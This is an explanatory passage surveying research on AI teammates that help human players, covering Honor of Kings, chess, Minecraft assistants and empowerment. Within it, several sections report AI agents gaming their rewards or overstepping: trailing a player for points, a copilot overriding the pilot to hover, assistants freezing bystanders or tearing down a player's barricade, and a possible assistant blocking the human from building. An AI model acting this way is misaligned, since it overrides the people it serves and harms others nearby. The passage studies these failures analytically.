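The game's provider recruited 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. Each could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight, or add their own. A high MVP score (the game's rating of an individual's performance) got the most votes, ahead of winning. The other goals in the top five were taking part in more of the team's fights, collecting more resources, and getting highlights (killing two or more opponents in quick succession).

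Gao and colleagues then turned the four goals other than winning into points. The human's hero earns 1 point for a kill and 1 for an assist, and loses 1 for a death. A highlight is worth 2 more, and picking up a health item or the bonus from certain monsters is worth 1. The hero also earns points for staying healthy, damaging opponents and joining fights. Most of the points for the MVP score are ones that Wukong already earned for its own hero.

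### Paying for improvement over a baseline

The obvious next step is to add the human's points to the agent's own. If $G$ is the agent's total future reward and $G^H$ is the human's, with later points counting for less in both, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G+\alpha\,G^{H}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the human's goals count. Gao and colleagues trained an agent this way for comparison. It followed the human around for the whole game and its win rate fell sharply.

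They explain that the raw total rewards the agent for things it had nothing to do with. A good player gets kills without help, but if the agent happens to be nearby, it gets the points anyway, and training may strengthen the habit of standing nearby.

They therefore try to separate the agent's contribution from what the human would have achieved regardless. They do this in two stages:

1. Freeze Wukong and have it play many games alongside a model of a human player. Train a network to estimate, from any position $s$, how many points the human can expect to earn. This is the baseline, $V_H^{0}(s)$.
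2. Freeze the baseline and continue training the agent. When it takes action $a$, compare the human's expected points with the baseline.

The difference is the human gain:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[G^{H}\mid s,a\right]-V_H^{0}(s)$$

A further network estimates $\hat\Delta(s)$, the average gain over only those actions that help. The agent becomes more or less likely to repeat an action depending on the sign of

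$$A(s,a)+\alpha\left[\Delta(s,a)-\hat\Delta(s)\right]$$

Here $A$ measures how much better the action is than usual for the agent's original reward, which includes winning. To see what the part in brackets does, suppose the human could expect 5 points from some position beside Wukong, and the new agent is equally likely to do any of three things:

| Agent's action | Human's expected points | Gain | Gain minus average positive gain |
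| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trails along behind | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Leaves a monster for the human | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Helps the human win a fight | 8 | 3 | +1 |

The two positive gains average 2. Trailing along now counts against the agent, and so does doing a small favour when it could have helped more.

The agent also has to stay good at the game, so Gao and colleagues kept its original reward and taught it to help the human model in only half of the training games. In the other half, it played in teams made up entirely of agents. A network summarises the human's recent play, which lets the agent adjust to different players.

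The argument about standing nearby is intuitive, but it can't fully explain why this method works better. In a given position, the baseline and the average gain are the same whatever the agent does. Subtracting them from the human's points leaves the actions in the same order and exactly as far apart: 5, 6 and 8 become −2, −1 and 1. In the basic form of this kind of training, subtracting any quantity $b(s)$ that doesn't depend on the action makes no difference on average, because

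$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0$$

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the last sum never changes. The raw-reward agent also had a baseline, equal to the points the human was expected to score with the agent as it currently played.

So the improvement presumably comes from how training works in practice, with noisy estimates and a limit on how far each update can move the policy. Gao and colleagues also mention filtering out actions that bring no gain. This would make a real difference in the policy updates, but their printed algorithm applies the filter only when training the network that estimates the average gain. Their experiment is good evidence that the two-stage method worked better in this game, but weaker evidence that rewarding the agent for the human's raw achievements must fail.

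### Results with a human model and with people

In simulation, the "human" was a network trained to imitate skilled players. It joined four agents of one kind, and each kind of agent played 10,000 games against a fixed opposing team. The human model did significantly better on all four goals with either the raw-reward or the human-gain agent than with Wukong. The human-gain agent helped more than the raw-reward agent on most of the goals, and its win rate dropped only slightly.

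The 30 players from the survey then played 20 matches each, with either four Wukong agents or four human-gain agents as teammates, and weren't told which they had. Gao and colleagues left out the raw-reward agent because it lost so often, and they slowed all the agents' reactions to bring them closer to those of skilled people. The opposing team was again four Wukong agents and the human model, which is tough for most people to beat.

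| | Top 30% players with Wukong | Top 30% players with human-gain agent | Top 1% players with Wukong | Top 1% players with human-gain agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate | 34% | 30% | 52% | 46.7% |
| MVP score | 7.44 | 9.10 | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Highlights | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Participation in fights | 41% | 59% | 46% | 58% |
| Resources | 4.98 | 5.80 | 5.30 | 6.28 |
| Gaming experience (1–5) | 2.40 | 4.01 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
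| Overall preference (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.95 | 3.06 | 4.19 |

On all four personal goals, the less skilled group did better with the human-gain agent than the top 1% did with Wukong. The less skilled group won less often than before but liked the agent much more. Participants earned $5 per match plus $2 for a win, so they had a small incentive to win.

The human-gain agent's effect on the win rate is uncertain. If each group split its 300 matches evenly between the two agents, the groups together won 129 of 300 with Wukong and 115 of 300 with the human-gain agent. Treating the matches as independent, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in the human-gain agent's favour to about 12 against it. The simulated games make a small drop more believable, since they also showed a lower win rate and provide far more data.

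In the questionnaire, a score of 3 for gaming experience or overall preference meant roughly the same as playing with human teammates. The top players rated Wukong at about that level and the others rated it lower, while both groups rated the human-gain agent higher than Wukong. The comparison with human teammates relies on participants' memories, because none of the matches included any.

Another reason to discount the ratings a little is that all participants read before playing that their AI teammates would assist them with their individual goals. This was really true of only one of the two agents, so some of Wukong's low marks may reflect disappointment. One player said the Wukong agents left them "feeling isolated and undervalued", which might have bothered them less if they hadn't been promised help.

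An agent can also balance winning against the human's personal achievements. Gao and colleagues added a switch that turns on helping only when the agent's estimate of how well the game is going passes a threshold. Raising the threshold brought more wins and fewer personal achievements for the human model. A developer could let players set the threshold themselves, depending on whether they prefer to chase highlights or climb the rankings.

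### Who chooses the goals

The survey produced one set of goals for everybody. Someone who is learning a new hero may want to practise rather than score, and someone who likes playing a healer may get the most satisfaction from keeping others alive. Neither goal was on the survey's list. Participants could add their own, but only the most popular goals went into the reward. The network that summarises a player's behaviour helps the agent predict how many points the player will get, but each goal is still worth the same number of points for everyone.

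All 30 were also experienced players, and the same people voted on the goals and later tested the agent. Their approval shows only that the agent served the sort of people it was designed for. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that they set out to help people reach given goals and leave open where those goals come from.

Another option is to start from what people report liking. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* looked for measurable features of Hanabi games that go along with players' ratings, with the idea that such a measure might later serve as a training reward. This would spare the developer from picking goals by hand. But an agent trained on the measure could find ways to raise it that players don't actually like, which is also the main worry about scoreboard goals. (An agent can also try to infer a player's goals from what they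 do, a much larger subject.)

### Easy kills

A kill earns the human the same point whether they won a hard duel or landed the last blow on an opponent the agent had nearly killed. The agent loses almost nothing by leaving that last blow to the human, because its own reward gives 1 point for an assist, the same as for a kill.

Highlights strengthen this incentive. Suppose the human has just killed one opponent and a second is almost dead. If the agent kills the second, the human gets at most 1 point, for the assist. If the agent leaves the kill to the human, the human gets 1 point for the kill and 2 for the highlight. Gao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2, so those 2 highlight points count as 4 in the agent's training, as much as the agent's own reward for destroying the enemy base. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the incentive, because the human would have had fewer highlights playing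 alongside Wukong.

In one example Gao and colleagues chose to illustrate the method, the player wants a monster's resources. Wukong competes for the monster and takes it, while the human-gain agent leaves it for the player. In their other example, the player heads for the top of the map. The human-gain agent comes along to help them get a highlight, while Wukong ignores them. Most players would probably call the second case teamwork. The first is closer to a gift, though many human teammates do the same for each other.

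The published results don't show how much of the improvement came from agents weakening enemies and leaving the kills to the human. Highlights roughly doubled for the less skilled group, but nobody reported who had done most of the damage beforehand, which would be easy to check from the game logs. A drop in the human's share of the damage in those fights would suggest that the agents were setting up the kills, while a steady or higher share would suggest that the human earned the extra highlights.

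This would not necessarily be bad. Players may enjoy an easy double kill regardless of how it came about, as people enjoy being set up for a tap-in at football. But if they realised that their teammates were holding back to let them score, the same highlights might feel worthless. Participants in this study knew that the agents were supposed to assist them and still gave high ratings, but they played 20 matches or fewer. It is unclear whether they would still be pleased after a few hundred.

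The choice of baseline also matters. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates augmentation, where a person does better with an AI than alone, from synergy, where the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. The *Honor of Kings* results show that people reach more of their goals with the new agent than with Wukong, which was trained without any regard for them. They don't show augmentation or synergy, and Wukong may be an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with four competent human teammates would be more informative.

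### When several people share a team

Every team in the study had one human and four agents. In an ordinary match, several people may share a team with the AI, and only one of them can take a given monster or land the last blow on a given enemy.

The simplest extension would add up the gains of all the humans. Suppose leaving a monster to Ann is worth 1.0 to her, and leaving it to Ben is worth 0.8 to him. An agent that maximises the total leaves the monster to Ann, and does so every time if the players' skills stay the same. Ben still shares any loss in win rate. Maximising the total favours whoever gains the most points from the same help, which will often be the better player.

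*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) studies a version of this problem in *Tetris*. Two people play cooperatively while an algorithm decides which of them gets each piece. The algorithm learns who scores better and would normally favour that person, so the researchers guaranteed both players a minimum share of the pieces, which mostly protects the weaker one. According to *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), their online study had 290 participants, and the fairness of the split had a significant effect on how much people trusted the system.

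A guaranteed share of pieces is easy to define in *Tetris*, but in *Honor of Kings* help takes many forms, and a player whose hero is meant to support others may not want monsters or kills at all. A fair agent would need some idea of what each person on the team wants.

### Chess with a much weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) keeps winning as the only goal, but each side in a chess game is a team of a strong engine and a much weaker one that plays like a human amateur. The partners can't discuss their plans. In one format, one partner is chosen at random before each move to play it. The other format is hand-and-brain chess, in which the "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type.

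An ordinary engine assumes that it will make all of its side's later moves itself. Suppose it can choose between a sharp sacrifice and a quiet developing move, and a coin toss decides who plays next for its side. The chances of winning might be:

| Move | If the engine plays next | If the weak partner plays next | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sacrifice | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Quiet move | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |

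The ordinary engine chooses its move by the first column, so it sacrifices. The sacrifice is the better chess move but the wrong one for its team, because the engine counts on perfect play from its partner, much as Carroll and colleagues' agent did when it went left. An engine that picks the quiet move would do 20 percentage points worse in a normal game.

The researchers built engines that take the weak players into account in three ways:

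- One searches ahead through possible continuations as engines usually do, but fills in the weak players' likely moves wherever they would be the ones moving.
- One looks only a short way ahead and picks the move with the best average result, given what the weak players will probably do.
- One learns by reinforcement learning from games in the shared format, so that it comes to prefer positions its partner can handle without calculating the partner's replies each time.

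These engines were weaker than a leading engine at ordinary chess, but beat it when each had a weak partner. This is clear evidence that playing well with a weak partner is a different skill from playing well alone. The rules give the partner a share of every game, so the engine can't take over all the work the way a strong cook can in an open *Overcooked* kitchen.

But a good part of the advantage came from exploiting the weak player on the opposing side, since an engine can look for positions in which that player is likely to blunder. When the researchers separated the two effects, setting traps for the weak opponent brought a higher score than helping the partner. Setting traps counts as skill-compatible play by their definition, but it is of little use to someone who wants an AI teammate to support them.

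Even the part that does help a partner may not give them more to do. A strong engine playing the brain can name a piece that has only one legal move, leaving the hand no choice. In the coin-toss format, it can steer towards positions where nearly any move is good enough. Both tactics raise the chance of winning with a weak partner by making that partner's decisions matter less. The chess engines are rewarded only for winning, so nothing discourages this, whereas a reward based on human gain would at least include what the partner achieved.

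The weak partners were all programs, and the engines also did badly with partners whose style they hadn't been prepared for. Researchers who followed Carroll and colleagues tried to fix the same weakness by varying the training partners.

### Later chess experiments

Knowing more chess doesn't make up for not knowing one's partners, according to Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*. Their team consisted of Maia, an engine that imitates human players, and a version of Leela, which learned chess by self-play. Whenever the two disagreed about the best move, a manager chose between their suggestions. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5, and the averages over 1,000 games against another engine were:

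| Who decides | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Strong engine as manager, short search | 0.48 |
| Strong engine as manager, best result | 0.50 |
| Manager trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Near-ideal manager that can simulate all the players | 0.80 |

With a deep search, the strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing for itself. As a manager, it gained very little from searching deeper, probably because it evaluated each suggestion as if it would play the rest of the game itself. The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess and was given only the position, not the suggested moves. It had learned which partner tends to do better in which kind of position, and this helped more than the strong engine's judgement.

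The result is less encouraging for teams in which one partner is far stronger, as is usually the case when a person plays with a capable AI. As Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions, the managers' advantage shrank until neither kind of manager did significantly better than Leela alone. The near-ideal manager still found positions where Maia's move was better, but these were few and hard to spot.

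People have since played hand-and-brain chess with an AI partner, though not with one of the skill-compatible engines. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 chess club members, from near-beginners to strong club players, for *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*. Each played with Maia, set to play like an intermediate club player, against a program of about the player's own strength. On each turn, the player could choose to be the hand or the brain.

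The participants won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. That is better than the even score expected against an equal opponent, but nobody played the same opponents alone or with an ordinary strong engine, so it is hard to tell how much the format or the partner contributed. Maia was a much better player than the weakest participants. Despite the wins, participants rated their satisfaction with the partner at 2.72 on a scale from 0 to 6, and their team's cohesion at 2.4.

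In interviews, several players described trying to work out the AI's intentions. It could communicate only by naming a piece or making a move, and one player wondered whether a choice that made no sense to them had some deeper reason. Another became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose. Some responded by always naming the piece themselves, to limit the damage the AI could do.

Maia is meant to play like a person, so its moves should be relatively easy for a human partner to understand. A skill-compatible engine might be harder to understand. It sometimes passes up the strongest move because its partner couldn't follow it up, and a partner who sees only the weaker move could easily think it was a mistake.

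## Helping when the human's goal is unknown

Gao and colleagues could reward their agent for helping because they had a list of what players want. Often there is no such list. Someone building in *Minecraft* may have a particular house in mind, but an AI teammate sees only the blocks placed so far. The teammate can try to work out the plan and help with it. Instead of guessing, it can also make it easier for the person to do whatever they like, for example by clearing a blocked path.

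### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the guessing approach into a formal model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of:

- the possible states of the game, $s$, and a rule for how one state leads to the next
- the actions open to the human, $a^H$, and to the AI, $a^R$
- a parameter $\theta$ that describes the human's goal, which only the human observes
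- a reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ that both players receive
- the probability of each $\theta$ at the start, which both players know.

As in other common-payoff games, the human and the AI try to maximise the same total reward. Here, that is the human's true reward, which only the human knows at the start. The AI therefore gains by learning the human's goal, and the human gains by revealing it, without anyone adding a bonus for learning or teaching.

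The AI learns by watching. If $b(\theta)$ is the probability it gives to a goal, then after seeing the human do $a^H$ it updates to

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$$

where $\pi_H$ is its model of what a person with that goal would do.

Suppose an AI teammate is preparing materials for a player who needs either planks or bricks, but not both. It has time to make 90 planks, 90 bricks or 50 of each. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use these numbers for paperclips and staples.) It could also watch until the player's choice is obvious, which would leave time for 63 of the right item. If each useful item is worth 1 point, the options are worth:

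| AI's choice | 50% sure of planks | 60% sure | 90% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 planks | 45 | 54 | 81 |
| 90 bricks | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Watch, then make 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |

The AI should watch unless it is more than 70% sure of one material. If watching took so long that it left time for only 45 items, it would never be the best choice. The AI should then make some of each material when its estimate for planks is between 44% and 56%, and otherwise make only the more likely one.

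*MindZero* (2026) describes the same tension in a task where a helper has to guess which two coloured blocks a simulated person wants to put together. A late guess is little use, but after a wrong guess the helper wastes time on the wrong goal before switching.

The AI could also ask the player. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant estimates the reward it could expect after hearing the answer, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with the reward it expects from acting now. If a question took as long as making 5 items, the AI with the planks and bricks would end up with 85, which is better than acting on a guess, even one that is 90% likely to be right. Questions and suggestions also take effort from the player, and in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the AI considers the effort of evaluating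 a proposal when choosing which one to make.

A helpful human may act differently because the AI is watching. In the original paperclip example, the person can value both paperclips and staples, and makes two items before the robot starts. Someone who values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49 would get 0.02 points more from making two staples than from making one of each. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points.

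Such teaching works only if the AI interprets the hint as the person meant it. This again requires shared conventions, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later work. In defining the best pair of policies, they assume that the two players can coordinate perfectly beforehand.

### AssistanceZero

Researchers had long solved only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in *AssistanceZero*. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified *Minecraft* world of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the person can see the design. The team gains a point each time placing or breaking a block brings the structure closer to the design, and loses a point each time it takes the structure further away.

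A standard reinforcement learning method failed here because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, which taught it to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

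Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. A Go program knows the rules and what counts as winning. The building assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are right, so its network has to predict both. From the game so far, the network estimates:

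- how promising each of the assistant's actions is
- how much reward is still to come
- how likely each type of block is at every position in the finished house
- how likely the person is to take each possible action next.

To choose an action, the assistant simulates many continuations:

1. It picks an action for itself that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities and works out the new position.
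3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible designs.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, and there uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
5. It uses the total to update its estimates for the actions that led there.

The assistant then favours the action it tried most often during the search. In training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the person's actions and the actual design.

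The averaging in step 3 makes the assistant careful. Suppose the network gives an 80% chance that a certain position should be stone. Placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If the chance is only 40%, the average is −0.2, and the assistant should do something else for now. It can start early on jobs that need little information, such as digging out a foundation after the person has marked its outline, but decorations have to wait until it is more certain of the goal.

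Training also needs a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues had 18 recorded games by five people. Networks that only imitated these recordings built too slowly. The one that best predicted people's moves had finished 41% of a house after ten minutes, while real people had finished 80%. Simulated builders trained by reinforcement learning were far too fast and predicted real people's actions badly. The researchers used a mixture of imitation and search, which reached 75%.

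### Does it help people build?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that resemble common AI products. One works like autocomplete for programmers. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the builder's next action without seeing the design, and it acts only when it is confident. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. Over 1,000 games with the simulated person, the averages were:

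| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-based assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-based assistant and 4.0 for the human player, with 90% margins of error between 0.3 and 0.5. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < 0.05).

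Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it would break the rest itself. Laidlaw and colleagues never programmed this behaviour. When a person breaks a block, the network gets evidence about the design, and that evidence often applies to neighbouring blocks too.

The study is small, but it is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from what a person does. It is weaker evidence that the assistant would be a good companion in ordinary *Minecraft*, because participants were copying a design that the game displayed as a transparent overlay, so saving them work was plainly useful. Many players build because they like placing blocks, and some make up the design as they go. An assistance game assumes that $\theta$ is fixed from the start, but if a player hasn't thought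 of a design yet, the assistant has nothing definite to infer.

The reward also doesn't distinguish between the person's blocks and the assistant's, so only uncertainty about the design keeps the assistant from building as much as it can. Better goal prediction could therefore make it more domineering. The general definition allows for a fix, because the reward can depend on who does what. For example, $\theta$ could be "this house, but leave the roof to me", although Laidlaw and colleagues' goals describe only the blocks.

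Since then, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, have studied how well a human and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds. In each round, the human sees the hidden state, but the assistant sees only the human's actions. Their algorithms guarantee that the pair's average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies could have achieved. They prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case limit, so an assistant can still do much better in a game with a lot of structure, such as building houses.

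### A wrong model of the player

All of this depends on $\pi_H$, the AI's model of how people act on their goals. In the planks and bricks example, suppose the AI is undecided when the player picks up a brick. It assumes that someone who needs bricks would do this 90% of the time and someone who needs planks only 10%, so it becomes 90% sure the player needs bricks and makes 90 of them, expecting 81 points. But suppose this player is new and often wanders about, so that the true figures are 60% and 40%. The AI should then be only 60% sure, and its choice is worth 54 points on average, so it should have kept watching.

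Beginners are especially hard to help because they are still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a person who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs while an assistant tries to help. The assistant improved results for most kinds of simulated learner when it had the right model of how they learned. When it assumed they already knew the best option and only made occasional slips, the results could be worse than with no help. In a game, a player who tries a new weapon three times may be testing it, in which case an AI teammate that starts collecting ammunition for it has wrongly assumed that the player prefers it.

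The obvious response is to use a better human model, such as Laidlaw and colleagues' mixture of imitation and search. It also helps to assume that people are only partly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational their robot assumed its teacher to be, and it did best at an intermediate setting. When the robot assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from watching, and when it assumed perfection, it couldn't tell many of the possible goals apart.

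### Empowerment

An AI can also help without any guess about the goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. It is useful to have options. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much someone's actions can influence what happens next. For a person in state $s$, it is

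$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s),\qquad I(A;S'\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)$$

Here $A$ is the person's action, or a short sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state that follows. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $I$ is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over how often the person might choose each action. Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity because it is the most information the person could send through their actions to someone who sees only the result.

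A player in a small room with one exit, to the north, can try to go north, south, east or west, or stay put. Only going north takes them out of the room, so they can choose between two outcomes, and their one-step empowerment is $\log_2 2=1$ bit. If a teammate opens a second exit that leads somewhere else, the player has three possible outcomes and their empowerment rises to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. With no exit, it is $\log_2 1=0$.

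A second exit to the same place would not increase the player's empowerment. If there is one exit but a teammate randomly blocks it half the time, empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.32 bits, because going north no longer reliably gets the player out. An agent that maximises the player's empowerment should therefore open useful doors and keep out of the way.

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) proposes companions driven by empowerment as an alternative to hand-written ones, which struggle when the game world keeps changing. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) argues that the method should suit any game where progress brings more options, such as better weapons or more buildings. It also reverses the goal to create enemies that reduce the player's empowerment.

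### Tests of empowerment as a reward

The first test with real people came from Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*. They add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the agent has:

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks in the centre of a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. They compared an assistant that used empowerment with one that kept a list of possible goals and updated their probabilities. When the list held two goals and one was right, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when the right goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. With the empowerment assistant, the person always reached the goal but took 4.8 steps.

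The failures came from the assistant putting a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so both were stuck. Moving the block would have increased the person's empowerment, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods.

In the human study, 20 people tried to land a spacecraft with a copilot that could override their controls. The two shared one craft, so the copilot wasn't quite an AI teammate with its own character. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the program estimated it by simulating ten random continuations from each position and measuring how widely the craft's final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot that received a bonus based on this estimate and 17% with one that didn't. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with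 the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the craft higher with it too (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the idea practical for more complicated games. It uses effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures the influence of the actions the person tends to take. In the room with one exit, a player who picks among the five actions at random has 0.72 bits of effective empowerment, because they use the exit only a fifth of the time.

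The program learns to estimate how likely a future state is given the person's action, and how likely it is without knowing the action. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\log\frac{P(s^{+}\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^{+}\mid s)}$$

If a soup is finished in 40% of games after the person adds an onion, but in only 10% of all games from that position, then adding the onion and finishing the soup scores $\log_2(0.4/0.1)=2$ bits. The assistant learns to create situations where the person's choices affect the outcome in this way.

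Myers and colleagues tested this in Overcooked with a partner that imitates human play. The average scores were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

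The assistant got no reward for soup, so it is impressive that it helped at all. But the experiment had no human players, and the last column shows how much of the score came from the partner. A teammate that pressed buttons at random scored 69 in Cramped Room, and in Coordination Ring even the best assistant averaged less than half a soup.

In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. An agent trying to score points would probably have filled the other pot. The assistant followed its partner's lead because that gave the partner's choice more effect.

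### When the player wants fewer options

A player in a survival game who barricades both exits to keep monsters out deliberately cuts their one-step empowerment from 1.58 bits to zero. An assistant whose only objective is to maximise the player's empowerment should therefore pull the barricade down. Spending all one's gold on a single item or finishing the game also reduces empowerment. In a real-life example from Myers and colleagues, having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having the child.

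Du and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they gave empowerment too much weight. The copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, so the craft never landed. Hovering kept empowerment high because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground. They fixed this by using a very small weight ($c=0.001$), so that the original reward for landing outweighs empowerment. This works for a game with a known objective, but it helps less when nobody has specified the player's goal.

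Effective empowerment may soften the problem, since it gives little weight to exits that a player never uses. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, it gives a lower bound on how well a person does on average across possible goals. But the proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over everything the person might want. Someone behind a barricade has one goal, so being well placed for the average goal doesn't help them. Myers and colleagues still list this conflict between empowerment and a person's actual goal as perhaps the main risk of the method.

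An assistant could sensibly combine the two approaches by keeping the player's options open while the goal is unclear and helping the player commit once it is clear. In the barricade example, a player who starts nailing boards over a door has given strong evidence of what they want, and the assistant could pass them the next board. Du and colleagues proposed work on such hybrids, but a hybrid assistant would still have to read the evidence correctly.

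### Helping one player at another's expense

If several people share a space, an assistant that gives one of them more influence can take it from the others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*) studies this on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each walk to their own goals, and an assistant learns to help only the user. The bystander counts as disempowered if their effective empowerment is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

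Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The bystander lost influence in this share of them:

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises user's empowerment | Assistant infers user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

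Assistants that infer the user's goal can also harm bystanders. The goal-inferring assistant left the bystander worst off, at least when it could freeze them. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and froze them to stop it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move randomly, so the empowerment assistant had less to gain from freezing them.

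The harm differed by layout. In one, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. The second case counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander, though many people would call it a failure to help rather than harm. The definition also counts any loss of influence, however small, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence but not how much they lost.

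The bystander here had separate goals, whereas teammates in a multiplayer game win or lose together. This should reduce the conflict but not remove it. An AI teammate devoted to one player could still hold a doorway open for that player while blocking the route another wanted to take.

Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Weighting the two people equally was also an arbitrary choice, and the method requires the assistant to know what actions every bystander can take.

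*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the standard measure of empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they can reach their goals, and for offering no way to combine several people's empowerment. Its alternative measures each person's ability to achieve whatever they might want, then combines these abilities in a way meant to be fair across people and over time. On a team, this would give an AI a reason to help a player who is running out of options, even if another player could make more use of its help.

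## Dividing decisions between player and AI

An assistant that has to guess what a player wants will sometimes guess wrong. The player can prevent this by giving it orders or agreeing on a plan with it, but both take time and attention. Developers therefore have to decide how much an AI does on its own initiative. The main options are:

| Arrangement | Who makes the plan | Who carries it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
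| AI acts alone | AI | AI |
| AI proposes and discusses | Both | Both |
| AI obeys commands | Player | AI, for the parts the player hands over |
| AI only advises | Player, after hearing the advice | Player |
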